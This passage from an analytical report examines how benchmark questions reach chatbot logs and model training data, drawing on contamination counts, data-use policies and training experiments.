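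In the January edition of the same index, Anthropic (2026) describes identifying coursework by giving Claude anonymised transcripts and asking it whether each user's purpose was personal, educational or work. An educational purpose covers essays, lab reports and lecture notes as well as exam questions. The holiday dip is therefore good evidence that students use Claude for their studies, but only indirect evidence that they paste in questions.

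### Job seekers

The evidence on job seekers is thin, and most of it concerns applications. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) examined undergraduates' chat logs and found that well-defined tasks such as writing job applications, coding and solving multiple-choice questions predicted continued use of ChatGPT. Mireshghallah and colleagues found enough job and visa applications in WildChat to give them their own category. These people were trying to get an interview, so their chats would add cover letters and CVs to the logs, and no coding benchmark contains those.

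The usage studies don't report how many people practise interview problems with a chatbot or secretly use one during an interview. Neither OpenAI's scheme nor the list of 21 tasks by Mireshghallah and colleagues has a category for these uses. A LeetCode problem would count as programming, as would a professional's broken database query or a beginner's first loop. The 4.2% figure for programming in ChatGPT is therefore at best an upper limit on interview practice in that sample, and the true figure could be much lower.

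The 4.2% share may also be changing. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programming's share of ChatGPT use fell because developers had moved to programming agents and tools inside their code editors. PPC Land reports a similar shift at Anthropic, where the share of computing and mathematical tasks dropped by 18% on Claude's website after August 2025 and rose by 14% in the service that other companies' software uses. Professionals have more reason to switch to such tools than someone with a single practice problem does. Exercises may therefore make up more of the programming questions still typed into a chatbot than before, but that is a guess.

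For coding benchmarks, it may not matter much whether a student or a job seeker pastes the problem. Finding the longest stretch of a list whose sum stays under a limit is an interview question, but an algorithms course could also set it. Computer science students were heavily over-represented in Anthropic's sample, and they could put many interview-style problems into chat logs without applying for a job.

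### Turning a share into a number of questions

The instructions for ChatGPT's classifier, which OpenAI has published in full, show why the tutoring share is a poor count of homework. Their examples of tutoring include "Can you explain derivatives and integrals?" and a question about how black holes work. A request to solve an equation for *x* counts as mathematical calculation. An essay about Abraham Lincoln, which sounds like a school assignment, falls under a writing category, and a short Python exercise falls under programming. Multiple-choice questions have no category of their own. A question about a company's current ratio might count as calculation, tutoring or a request for specific information, depending on how the student phrased it.

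The category can also change partway through a conversation, because the classifier goes by the latest message. If a pupil pastes in a problem and then sends four follow-up questions about the method, the log contains one homework question but five messages, and four or five of them might count as tutoring. If the pupil uploads a photograph of the worksheet instead, the classifier may label that message as image analysis.

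Message length also suggests that users paste text into chatbots. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the average WildChat prompt has 296 tokens, the pieces into which a model divides text, compared with 70 in LMSYS-Chat-1M. In English, 296 tokens is about 220 words, more than most people would want to type. But the pasted text may be a draft email, a long set of instructions for a story or a page of code rather than an exam or homework question. About two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT are for changes to text that the user has supplied.

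ChatGPT users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. At 10.2%, some 270 million of those were about tutoring or teaching. If only one in 50 of these contained a complete question from a worksheet, textbook or practice exam, a proportion chosen for illustration, users would be pasting in more than 5 million questions a day, or about 2 billion a year. That excludes any questions in messages classed as calculation or programming.

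At the training and filtering shares used in the earlier examples (1% and 50%), 10 million of those questions would reach training in a year. If users drew them evenly from a pool of 100 million different questions, each would appear about 20 times a year in the logs and 0.1 times, on average, in the training data. A practice question 100 times as popular as the average would appear in the training data 10 times.

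Usage studies don't measure how large the pool of questions is or how often people ask particular ones. Only a search of the chat logs can show whether people have pasted in actual test items.

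## Benchmark questions found in public chat logs

The argument's third claim, that pasted text matches actual test items, is true of at least one chat log. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, researchers found about one in ten of MMLU's questions, one in eleven of GSM8K's and more than one in six of HumanEval's. Students and job seekers are probably not the main source of these matches. They have no reason to paste in HumanEval's tasks, yet a larger share of those turned up than of MMLU's questions, which students do revise from.

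The counts come from *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers wanted to train on public datasets, including chat logs, and first had to find out which datasets contained questions from the tests they planned to use.

### Matching eight words at a time

The simplest search looks for the whole test question, but a single changed word defeats it. Software can also compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. Lambert and colleagues tried both. Embeddings ought to catch rewordings, but the researchers found it hard to tell a reworded test question from another question on the same subject. They got the most useful results from n-gram overlap, which looks for runs of consecutive tokens that two texts share. They used runs of eight, with this rule:

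A token in the test question counts as a match if it lies in a run of eight tokens that also appears in the user's text. The question counts as overlapping with the log if more than half of the question's tokens match a single conversation.

They searched only what users typed and ignored the chatbots' replies, because developers often replace the replies before training.

The baker problem has 20 words: "A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50 rolls before noon. How many rolls are left?" If each word counts as one token, the rule gives these results:

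| What the user typed | Matching words | Overlap? |
|---|---|---|
| The whole problem, plus "explain every step" | 20 of 20 | Yes |
| The first sentence only | 15 of 20 | Yes |
| The problem with 55 instead of 50 | 19 of 20 | Yes |
| The problem with 55 instead of 50 and 15 instead of 12 | 8 of 20 | No |
| "6 trays of a dozen rolls, 50 gone by noon, how many remain?" | 0 of 20 | No |

Changing 50 to 55 leaves only that word unmatched. The 11 words before it and the eight words after it still match, because each stretch is long enough to contain a shared run of eight words. Also changing the 12 splits the 11 words into runs of six and four, which are too short to count. The added request doesn't affect the percentage, which is a share of the test question, not of the user's message.

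The rule is good at finding questions copied from a file but poor at finding reworded ones. It can't match a question of fewer than eight tokens, or one in a photograph. A few differences in mathematical notation can also prevent a match. The MATH benchmark stores its formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting code that writes one half as `\frac{1}{2}`. A researcher who pastes from the file keeps the code, while a pupil copying the same problem from a worksheet would type 1/2. The counts therefore probably miss more questions from students than from testers.

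The rule can also overcount. Some tests repeat long wording across many questions, and if it makes up more than half of each one, a single pasted question matches them all. This may have happened in BIG-Bench Hard, where the puzzles within a task often differ only in a few names or numbers. In AGIEval, several reading questions can share a passage, so a user who pastes the passage with one question may appear to have pasted the others too.

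### The counts

Lambert and colleagues listed every case where a dataset overlapped with more than 5% of a test. The table shows their figures for LMSYS-Chat-1M and for the GPT-4 conversations in WildChat.

| Benchmark | Contents | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval (English) | Exam questions | 18.7% | 5% or less |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 17.7% | 5% or less |
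| MMLU | Exam and textbook questions | 10.3% | 5% or less |
| GSM8K | School-style word problems | 8.9% | 5% or less |
| AlpacaEval | Open-ended requests for comparing chatbots | 46.5% | 5% or less |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Puzzles written to test models | 10.6% | 5% or less |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite a common misconception | 9.2% | 5% or less |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 9.4% | 5% or less |
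| JailbreakTrigger | Attempts to get round safety rules | 75.0% | 9.0% |
| Do-Anything-Now | Attempts to get round safety rules | 90.3% | 54.0% |

HumanEval is small, so 17.7% of it is only 29 tasks. The GSM8K figure is about a hundred problems, and the MMLU figure about 1,500 questions. Each question counts once, however many people pasted it in, so the percentages measure how much of a test is in the log but not how many copies of each question there are. The number of copies matters for training. In the experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues, ten copies of a problem made almost no difference to small models.

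Lambert and colleagues concluded that collections of real chatbot conversations are likely to overlap with benchmarks and advised developers to clean them before training. They excluded all of LMSYS-Chat-1M from their own training data.

The two sets of jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a chatbot ignore its safety rules, have by far the highest figures in the table, followed by AlpacaEval. Exam, homework and coding benchmarks don't stand out. Part of the AlpacaEval figure may reflect text copied from chats into the benchmark, because its makers took some of their requests from earlier chat collections and from questions that the team behind the LMSYS site had used to compare chatbots.

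The jailbreaks best illustrate how chat logs could contaminate a benchmark. Users share these prompts online and have an obvious reason to paste them in word for word, much as students are assumed to do with homework. But there are fewer different prompts involved than the percentages suggest. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the open model of that name, explains that Do-Anything-Now combines a stock of jailbreak templates with various harmful requests. A template is usually much longer than the request, so one popular template in a log can match many test items.

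### Students or model testers

GSM8K and HumanEval are the most informative benchmarks in the table because almost no one except model testers has a reason to paste in their exact questions. Even if a few GSM8K problems appear in worksheets, pupils are unlikely to have entered about a hundred different ones on a single demonstration site within five months.

Coincidence is also a poor explanation. Many beginners must have asked a chatbot for a function that adds 1 to every number in a list, but a HumanEval task also gives the function's name, a description and usually some worked examples. A user would almost have to copy the task from the benchmark to match more than half of it in runs of eight.

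Some of the people who entered benchmark questions may have been hobbyists trying out a question they had seen online, and others may have been researchers running a whole file of questions through a model. Zheng and colleagues suspected that scripts had sent some of the site's prompts, which would be consistent with researchers doing this.

Students or testers could have entered the MMLU and AGIEval questions, but the percentages are little evidence that students added many. MMLU's 10.3% is almost the same as the 10.6% for BIG-Bench Hard, which hardly any student has seen. If testers could put a tenth of BIG-Bench Hard into the log, they could have done the same with MMLU, which was already a standard test.

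It is less certain that TruthfulQA questions in chat logs were copied from the benchmark. They are short and concern things people wonder about, such as old wives' tales, so a user might type one almost word for word without knowing of the benchmark.

The list for LMSYS-Chat-1M includes only benchmarks that passed 5%, which GSM8K did and MATH did not. This is some evidence against the idea that students supply the test items, because students practise on MATH's competition problems and not on GSM8K's. However, the difference in notation may have hidden some students' pastes. Testers may also have had little interest in MATH in mid-2023, when most of the models on the site would have failed nearly all of it.

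GPQA is missing too, but for a simpler reason. It came out in November 2023, three months after the last conversation in the collection.

Some datasets other than chat logs overlapped much more with the same benchmarks. Lambert and colleagues found 70.7% of HumanEval in Evol CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises generated by a language model, and 30.7% of MATH in the training set Daring-Anteater.

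### A smaller log with fewer matches

WildChat looks much cleaner than LMSYS-Chat-1M partly because of a difference in size. The GPT-4 part of WildChat has 241,307 prompts, while LMSYS-Chat-1M has a million conversations, and any given question is less likely to appear in a smaller log.

A rough calculation can allow for this. An AGIEval question had an 18.7% chance of being in LMSYS-Chat-1M and so an 81.3% chance of being absent. If WildChat's users pasted in such questions equally often, and independently of one another, the expected overlap in the smaller log would be

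> 1 − 0.813^0.241 ≈ 4.9%

which is just below the 5% needed to appear in the table. The same calculation gives 4.6% for HumanEval, 2.6% for MMLU and 2.2% for GSM8K. Their absence from the WildChat list therefore doesn't show that WildChat's users pasted in fewer of them. For AlpacaEval the calculation gives 14%, so its absence suggests that WildChat attracted fewer people who wanted to compare chatbots.

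AGIEval allows a stricter comparison. Lambert and colleagues reserved AGIEval and a few other tests for a final check of their models, and they removed every training set that overlapped with more than 2% of any reserved test. They kept WildChat, so if they applied their rule as described, at most 2% of AGIEval was in the GPT-4 part of WildChat, less than half of the expected 4.9%.

Students probably don't explain that gap. Chang and colleagues found that requests for tutoring or teaching made up about 7% of both LMSYS-Chat-1M and the larger release of WildChat. If students had supplied most of the AGIEval questions, the two logs should have contained them at similar rates. More than half of the matches in LMSYS-Chat-1M therefore probably came from something its users did more often than WildChat's, most likely testing models.

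The calculation is only a guide. Testers often submit questions in batches, so one person with a script could account for most of a benchmark's overlap, and people who chose GPT-4 may have differed from other WildChat users. But ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share, shows a similar pattern. It overlapped with 19.2% of AlpacaEval and 19.1% of TruthfulQA, while no exam, homework or coding benchmark exceeded the 5% threshold. This is weaker evidence than it looks because ShareGPT is far smaller than the other two collections.

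These percentages can't be applied directly to ChatGPT, because most of its users aren't there to test it. But ChatGPT's size could make up for that. The conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M contain about two million user messages, while ChatGPT received 2.6 billion a day in June 2025, or 1,300 times as many. Even if ChatGPT users were a thousand times less likely, per message, to paste in a GSM8K problem than LMSYS-Chat-1M users, an average problem would still arrive about once every nine days. At that rate, ChatGPT's logs could collect nearly the whole test in a year or two.

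### What researchers typed into ChatGPT

Balloccu and colleagues found direct evidence that researchers gave benchmarks to ChatGPT. They reviewed papers published between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and early October 2023. Of the 255 papers they found, 212 had tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in a relevant way.

Balloccu and colleagues then checked whether each team had used the ChatGPT website or the API, which lets other software use the model. OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on what people typed into the website, but from March 2023 it did not train on data sent through the API. In 90 of the 212 papers (42%), the researchers had used the website. Balloccu and colleagues estimated that these teams had submitted 4,714,753 samples from 263 datasets. For more than half of the datasets, the teams had submitted over 95% of the questions in the part they used.

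Only about 5.6% of the total, or some 264,000 samples, definitely came from test sets or from development sets, which researchers use to tune a model before the final test. About 94% came from datasets that researchers had treated as a whole, without separating training questions from test questions. When a paper didn't mention taking a sample, Balloccu and colleagues assumed that the researchers had submitted the whole dataset. This assumption is more realistic than the website's text box and usage limits suggest, because programmers soon wrote unofficial tools to automate submissions, and many of the papers mention using one.

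In other ways the total is too low, because it leaves out unpublished experiments and the informal trials researchers run to adjust their prompts before the real test. It also leaves out data sent through the API before March 2023, which OpenAI's policy at the time allowed the company to train on.

Most of the datasets that testers exposed were not homework or coding tests. Balloccu and colleagues sorted the public ones by task and counted nine for mathematics, one for programming, 16 for commonsense reasoning and 26 for sentiment analysis, in which a model judges whether a text is positive or negative. Testers had submitted eight of the nine maths datasets almost in full.

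Exams appear mainly among the datasets that researchers compiled themselves. These often took the form of exams in medicine, physics, psychology or law, because people in many fields wanted to know whether ChatGPT could pass their own tests. A lecturer who types last year's physics paper into ChatGPT to test it leaves much the same record as a student revising from that paper, so a log full of real exam questions may not have come from students.

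Some of the researchers also gave ChatGPT the correct answers, either as examples to follow or so that it could mark other answers. Balloccu and colleagues call this the worst kind of leak. Some teams never released the exams they had written, so OpenAI may be the only other organisation with a copy.

All of this shows that benchmark data was exposed, not that OpenAI trained on it. The policy allowed OpenAI to use the conversations, but nobody outside the company knows which ones it selected or whether it filtered out known benchmarks first. Users could opt out of training, but Balloccu and colleagues found no sign that any of the researchers had. The survey is also dated, since use of the website for such tests fell quickly once the API became available in March 2023, though it had not stopped by September.

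### Newer searches

Developers now search their training data more thoroughly than Lambert and colleagues did, but their published figures give less information about chat logs. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a search of all the training data for questions from 208 benchmarks. The developers found that contamination was rare. The highest rate was 0.026% of documents, in a set of reasoning examples.

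The 0.026% figure can't be compared with the ones for LMSYS-Chat-1M because it is a share of training documents, not of test questions. A tiny share of the documents can contain a large share of a test. In a million documents, 0.026% is 260, which is more than enough to hold every task in HumanEval. If each of the 29 HumanEval tasks in LMSYS-Chat-1M appeared in just one conversation, those conversations would make up 0.003% of the collection.

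*Olmo 3* should be the nearest successor to the Tülu 3 count for chat logs, since the same institute used tens of thousands of WildChat prompts to train the model and searched all the post-training data with the same tools. To reduce false matches, the developers added rules to ignore stock phrases unrelated to the task and, in maths data, runs made up mostly of single characters, which are usually symbols. But their table of filtering results for WildChat covers matters such as formatting, unsafe content and repetition, and has no column for overlap with benchmarks.

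Other developers have tried to catch questions that an 8-gram search misses. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss open model trained partly on WildChat conversations, describes a method that adds up all the stretches of text a prompt shares with a test question. The method found hundreds of translated benchmark problems. In one example, the instruction was in English in the training data and Urdu in the benchmark, but both versions contained the same long formula. A translated word problem has no such formula, so the method would probably miss the baker problem in Urdu.

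*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) used n-grams and embeddings only to pick out suspicious pairs of texts, then used another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to check whether the training example gave away the test question. This addresses the problem that led Lambert and colleagues to avoid embeddings, because the second model can distinguish questions that are the same from those that are only similar. It could well match "6 trays of a dozen rolls" to the baker problem. The search covered user messages and prompts from all of the post-training data, and chat logs are only one possible source of that data.

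WildChat-4.8M would be the best place for a new count, but no one appears to have published a search of it for exam questions or LeetCode problems. Much of it appears repetitive. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) started with about a million English conversations from this release, after removing exact duplicates and everything already in the earlier release. Removing conversations that shared frequently repeated seven-word sequences left 247,830.

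Repetition on that scale suggests that people used scripts, but not necessarily to run benchmarks. In the earlier release, *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found prompt templates that people had reused with small changes, one of them in as many as 81,196 conversations. Someone running a benchmark produces this pattern by repeating the same instructions with a new question at the end, but so does someone using a free chatbot to write thousands of product descriptions.

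WildChat's timestamps and hashed IP addresses could in some cases help distinguish students asking benchmark questions from people testing models. If forty copies of an MMLU question came from forty addresses over a year, most of them probably came from students. If they came from one address within an hour, along with the next fifty questions in the MMLU file, someone was testing a model.

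## How a conversation enters training and what it teaches

OpenAI trains its models on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, so a test question that someone pastes into ChatGPT can reach a later model's training data. Whether the question will raise that model's score is much less certain. One research team added six whole benchmarks to a small training set, and the resulting model scored nearly 11 points higher on average than one trained on ordinary data. Another team removed a real chat log from a much larger training set, and the model's maths scores hardly changed.

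### What the terms allow

Chatbot companies have one set of rules for consumer accounts and another for businesses and the API. The table compares OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (updated March 2026), Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and the terms of use of the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

| Company | Consumer chats | Business and API use |
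|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trains on them unless the user opts out | Does not train on it unless the customer opts in |
| Anthropic | May train on them if the user agrees | Outside the consumer terms |
| Google | May train on them while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Outside this notice; work and school accounts may have other terms |
| DeepSeek | May use them "to a minimal extent" unless the user opts out | The general terms include the API, which also has terms of its own |

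Anthropic's earlier policy ruled out training on users' conversations, with exceptions such as chats flagged for safety review. In August 2025 the company began asking people on its Free, Pro and Max plans whether it could train on their chats, and gave existing users until October 8 to decide. The choice covers new chats and any old ones that the user resumes, including sessions with the programming tool Claude Code. If the user agrees, Anthropic keeps the chats for five years instead of 30 days.

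Chat logs that are stored for years could contaminate benchmarks that don't exist yet. Suppose a student pastes in a practice question in 2026, a company trains on it in 2027, and researchers put the same question into a new benchmark in 2028. The company could not have filtered the question out as a test item in 2027, because the benchmark did not exist yet.

Opting out also has limits. At OpenAI, it applies only to new conversations. Google does not use chats to improve its AI models while "Keep Activity" is off, unless the user sends feedback. It then also collects that user's chats from the last 24 hours, so a pupil who reports a wrong answer to the baker problem might hand over the rest of the worksheet. If human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it. Anthropic, by contrast, says it will not use deleted conversations for future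 training.

The companies don't say how many people opt out. The number would affect the ranking of benchmarks only if students and testers opted out at different rates.

Whether people use the consumer site or the API probably affects the ranking more. Researchers who once typed benchmarks into the ChatGPT website can now use the API, whose data OpenAI leaves out of training by default. OpenAI's training pool should therefore contain a larger share of students, and fewer people running whole benchmarks, than the LMSYS site attracted. However, OpenAI invites API customers to share their inputs, outputs and evaluation data to inform future testing and training. A lab that ran a benchmark with this setting on could give OpenAI both the questions and the answer key.

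Some students' chats are also excluded from the training data. Claude for Education comes under Anthropic's commercial terms, so the consumer setting doesn't apply to homework that a student does through a university's licence.

### What companies say they do

Permission to train on a chat is weak evidence that a company has done so, but OpenAI says ChatGPT improves by further training on people's conversations. Google says human reviewers read a subset of chats, judge whether the replies were poor and suggest better ones, which the company uses to improve its models. A homework question that got a bad answer could therefore enter training with a good one.

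In a description of its training methods, DeepSeek says its researchers produce the question-and-answer pairs for post-training, "with a small portion potentially based on user input". DeepSeek (2026) repeats this in the documentation for its V3.2 model and names public web data and licensed datasets as the two main sources for pre-training. If that is accurate, DeepSeek's users affect its models mainly in post-training. But "potentially" leaves open the possibility that none of the pairs come from users.

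None of these companies has published how many chats it selects, what share are homework, or the results of checking them against benchmarks. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* notes that DeepSeek has not fully explained how it obtained the data that turned its V3 model into the reasoning model R1. One would expect maths and programming questions to be most useful at that stage.

### From a log to a training example

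The path is much easier to follow in open models. Lambert and colleagues, who built Tülu 3, started with the WildChat conversations that GPT-4 had answered, because they wanted answers from the best model available. They dropped empty messages and those with certain keywords, such as "OpenAI", and removed about 5% of the dataset because it matched safety tests. Of the 241,307 prompts in this subset, they used 100,000 for supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training where a model learns from examples of good answers.

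They generally kept replies that people or leading models had written. When a dataset's replies came from a weaker model, they had GPT-4o write new ones. They also used 100,000 WildChat prompts for preference tuning, in which a judge picks the best of two or more new answers to a prompt and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like it.

In the baker conversation, the pupil corrected the chatbot's first answer. If a developer trains a model on the whole exchange, the training data includes the mistake, the correction and the new solution. If the developer instead keeps only the pupil's first message and has a better model answer it, only the question comes from the log, so the quality of the original reply no longer matters.

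Other developers can obtain logs without running a chatbot. Anyone can download WildChat, and the makers of Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and Apertus all used it. Lambert and colleagues rejected ShareGPT, another collection of conversations, because the people who shared them had not agreed to their use in training. But the developers of Vicuna, the most used model on the LMSYS site, had already trained it on ShareGPT data. ShareGPT prompts were also in other training sets, including UltraFeedback, so Lambert and colleagues had to trace where each part of those sets came from.

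A shared link can have the same effect on a smaller scale. DeepSeek warns users that if they publish a link to a conversation on the open web, other parties may collect the conversation with web crawlers. The company asks crawlers not to collect these conversations but can't enforce the request. Turning off training in the app doesn't affect copies that others have already made.

### Learning without an answer key

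A pasted question usually comes without its official answer, and the chatbot's reply may be wrong. A model trained on the conversation can still learn something from it, but how much depends on the type of training.

The least a model can learn from a conversation is the wording of the question. In pre-training, a model learns to predict all of a text, including the question, while supervised fine-tuning usually trains it to predict only the reply to a given question. A log used for fine-tuning in this way doesn't directly train the model to recite questions. This is another reason to suspect that ERNIE, which recited test questions in their original order, learned them from a copied file in its pre-training data. Any gain from wording alone is probably small, because knowing the wording doesn't give a model the answer.

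A new answer from a better model adds much more. The 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 gets 93.5% of GSM8K right, so if a developer had it answer GSM8K problems found in a log, its answers would be almost as good as the official answer file. For easy school maths, then, it hardly matters that users leave out the answers. On MATH the model gets 63%, so more than a third of its answers would be wrong. The gain is likely to be largest when a strong model writes solutions for a much weaker one, since a model that already solves the baker problem every time can't improve on it.

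A user's correction can also act as an answer key. The pupil typed 22 from the answer sheet, and a developer who keeps the whole conversation passes that answer on to the model. A reviewer who reads the chat could use it too. But pupils misread answer sheets, and some users insist on a wrong answer, so the developer would have to decide when to believe them.

### Letting the model vote

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its better answers, and it normally needs a correct answer to check against. *TTRL* (Zuo et al., 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, used a vote instead. The model answers each question many times, and the most common answer becomes a provisional key. Attempts that match the key get a reward of 1, and the others get 0.

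The training questions can come from the test itself. *CoRE* (2026), which develops the method further, describes training the model on the unlabelled test set and using the official answers only to measure and analyse the results. Zuo and colleagues reported strong performance from this method, although they had not given the model any of the answers.

Suppose the model tries the baker problem ten times and answers 22 six times, 28 three times and 12 once. The most common answer, 22, becomes the provisional key. Attempts that match it get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, so the average reward is 0.6. A common training method subtracts this average from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The attempts that gave 22 score about +0.8 and the rest about −1.2, so the update makes 22 more likely. If all ten attempts had agreed, every score would have been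 zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question.

On a benchmark that counts one attempt per question, this model would have averaged 60% on the baker problem before training. After training, it might answer 22 nearly every time and score close to 100%. The model already gave the right answer more often than any other, and training on the answer that won the vote made it do so consistently.

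The same process can make a model consistently wrong. The next table shows how often a vote picks the right answer when there are only two possible answers and the attempts are independent.

| Chance that one attempt is right | Vote of 5 attempts is right | Vote of 25 attempts is right |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 15% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 80% | 94% | More than 99% |

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error, both of which occur here. At 60% the model usually gives the right answer, but a vote over a few attempts can still pick a wrong one by chance, and adding attempts fixes that. At 40% the model usually gives the wrong answer, so adding attempts makes the wrong result more certain.

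How often the second kind occurs depends on the questions. According to *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the most frequent answer is not always correct, especially on complex reasoning tasks, where many attempts can share the same systematic mistake. When that happens, training rewards the mistake. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this failure. If the right answer becomes rare enough, the model may stop producing it, which leaves training with no correct answer to reward.

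The form of the question also matters. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, 2026) reports that, for models that answer questions about images, voting works on multiple-choice questions but often fails on open-ended ones. In one example, the right answer, "hummingbird", lost the vote to "bird". If language models behave the same way, MMLU's multiple-choice questions would be better material for this kind of training than GSM8K problems, although a number leaves less room than a species name for nearly right answers.

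Gains on well-known maths tests are also in doubt because some of the models in such experiments, particularly Qwen models on MATH-500, may already have been trained on the problems.

Chat logs would suit test-time training because they contain many questions without official answers. It is unknown whether any company uses its logs this way. Test-time training concentrates on a single set of questions, while the few test items in a log would be scattered among many others.

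### Adding six benchmarks on purpose

*On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest measurement of what leaked questions can do. The study's aim was to find out whether outsiders could tell that a model had trained on a test, so the researchers had to train some models on tests.

One experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and six benchmarks containing 1,244 questions in total. Five benchmarks covered maths and other quantitative problems, and the sixth was the hardest part of GPQA. A stronger model, QwQ-32B, wrote a step-by-step solution to each question. The training set consisted of 10,000 ordinary reasoning examples plus three copies of every benchmark question with its solution.

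The table compares the result with two models trained on ordinary examples alone. (The GPQA scores of the last two models follow from the averages.)

| Benchmark | 15,000 ordinary examples | 10,000 ordinary examples plus the benchmarks | 1.2 million ordinary examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 92.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 29.2 | 40.0 | 62.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 21.7 | 40.0 | 60.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 50.8 | 58.5 | 63.7 |
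| Minerva Math | 34.0 | 44.5 | 37.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 41.7 | 59.1 | 50.9 |
| Average | 42.5 | 53.3 | 61.2 |

Training on the leaked questions raised scores by nearly 11 points on average. Training on uncontaminated data raised them more but took 87 times as many examples, and the contaminated model still scored higher on Minerva Math and GPQA. Scores on the smaller tests are less reliable. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so the 18-point rise on AIME 2025 amounts to five or six problems.

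The two smaller training sets differed in more than the leaked questions, but another comparison mostly avoids that problem. Wang and colleagues trained the same model on 10,000 ordinary examples, with and without three copies of half of each benchmark's questions. The average score was 38.4 without the copies and 47.2 with them.

This was close to ideal contamination, because QwQ-32B had up to 64 tries at each question and the researchers used the official answers to select a correct solution. That selection isn't possible with a chat log that has no answer key. But QwQ-32B never solved 43% of the Minerva Math problems, and for those the researchers included one of its wrong solutions. The score on Minerva Math still rose by more than 10 points. So a set of leaked questions can help a model even if many of the solutions are wrong, and this is probably also true of questions from chat logs.

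The test questions affected scores much less when the researchers introduced them through reinforcement learning. They first trained the model on ordinary examples, then rewarded it for correct answers, either to new maths problems alone or to a mixture that included the test questions. The model averaged 40.5 with the new problems and 39.7 with the mixture. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another open model, averaged 35.4 and 37.6. Wang and colleagues see no significant difference, at least in such short runs.

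These rewards came from the official answers. If those added so little, rewards based on a majority vote would presumably have added no more in runs of the same length. But commercial developers train for far longer, and Wang and colleagues note that reinforcement learning usually needs many more steps to make a large difference.

### Taking a real log away

Lambert and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the full Tülu 3 fine-tuning set, then repeated the training without WildChat to find out what its conversations had contributed. In a separate run, they left out the maths datasets instead.

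| Benchmark | Full training set | Without WildChat | Without the maths datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 75.8 | 64.1 |
| MATH | 31.5 | 31.8 | 23.5 |
| MMLU | 62.1 | 61.0 | 62.2 |
| HumanEval | 86.2 | 85.3 | 86.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 67.9 | 65.6 | 68.9 |
| AlpacaEval | 12.4 | 7.5 | 12.0 |

When trained without WildChat, the model solved four or five fewer GSM8K problems and scored slightly higher on MATH. Its score fell more on BIG-Bench Hard, whose puzzles students have no reason to paste into a chat, and most on AlpacaEval's open-ended requests. The model seems to have lost useful practice in conversation. If students' leaked homework had been raising the scores, the maths scores would probably have fallen most.

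But the experiment had little chance of detecting leaked GSM8K questions. Under the rule that Lambert and colleagues used for cleaning their data, at most about 2% of GSM8K could have been in this part of WildChat, or some 20 of its 1,000 or so test questions. They trained on 100,000 of the 241,307 prompts, so about eight of the 20 would have got through:

> 20 × 100,000 / 241,307 ≈ 8

The model trained without WildChat got three-quarters of GSM8K right, so it would have missed about two of the eight questions. Learning both answers from WildChat would have raised its score by only 0.2 points. The difference that Lambert and colleagues found, 0.4 points, is no larger than one might expect from chance.

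The two experiments therefore don't contradict each other. They differ in almost everything that determines the effect:

| | Six benchmarks added | WildChat in Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions in training | All 1,244 | About 8 from GSM8K, at most |
| Copies of each | 3 | Probably 1 |
| Passes through the data | 5 | 2 |
| Size of the training set | 13,735 | 939,344 |
| Source of the solutions | QwQ-32B, checked against the official answers | GPT-4's original replies, unchecked |

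In the deliberate experiment, the model trained on each test question about 15 times, and one in every 4,600 training examples was a copy of that question. In Tülu 3, a test question would have been one of 939,344 examples, and the model would have trained on it twice.

The model already had plenty of questions similar to those in the benchmarks, and WildChat would have added few. Tülu 3's maths datasets contain about 334,000 prompts, mostly written by language models. Mathematical calculation makes up about 1.5% of the larger WildChat release. At that rate, the 100,000 WildChat prompts would include roughly 1,500 calculations, less than half a per cent of what the maths datasets provided. Removing the maths datasets lowered the model's score by 12 points on GSM8K and 8 on MATH, so practice on similar questions clearly worked.

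A company that trains on its own chatbot's logs could be in a different position, because its users may have pasted in a popular practice question thousands of times and it can select the chats that contain maths. But other conversations in the log would dilute any one question. Five copies in a training set of 10 million conversations would be one example in 2 million, a share about 440 times smaller than in the deliberate experiment.

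Lambert and colleagues also report a small piece of contrary evidence. While building the training set, they removed, over several rounds, examples that matched test questions, and the model's performance dropped slightly. Either the matching examples had inflated the scores or they were good practice material, and the average scores don't show which.

### Copies, model size and forgetting

The number of copies alone is a poor measure of contamination. Wang and colleagues found a large effect from three copies, while Schaeffer and colleagues found almost none from ten. Wang's Qwen model was about 20 times the size of the largest model in Schaeffer's earlier experiment and could already solve many of the problems. It also went through the data five times, late in training, with few other examples to dilute the effect.

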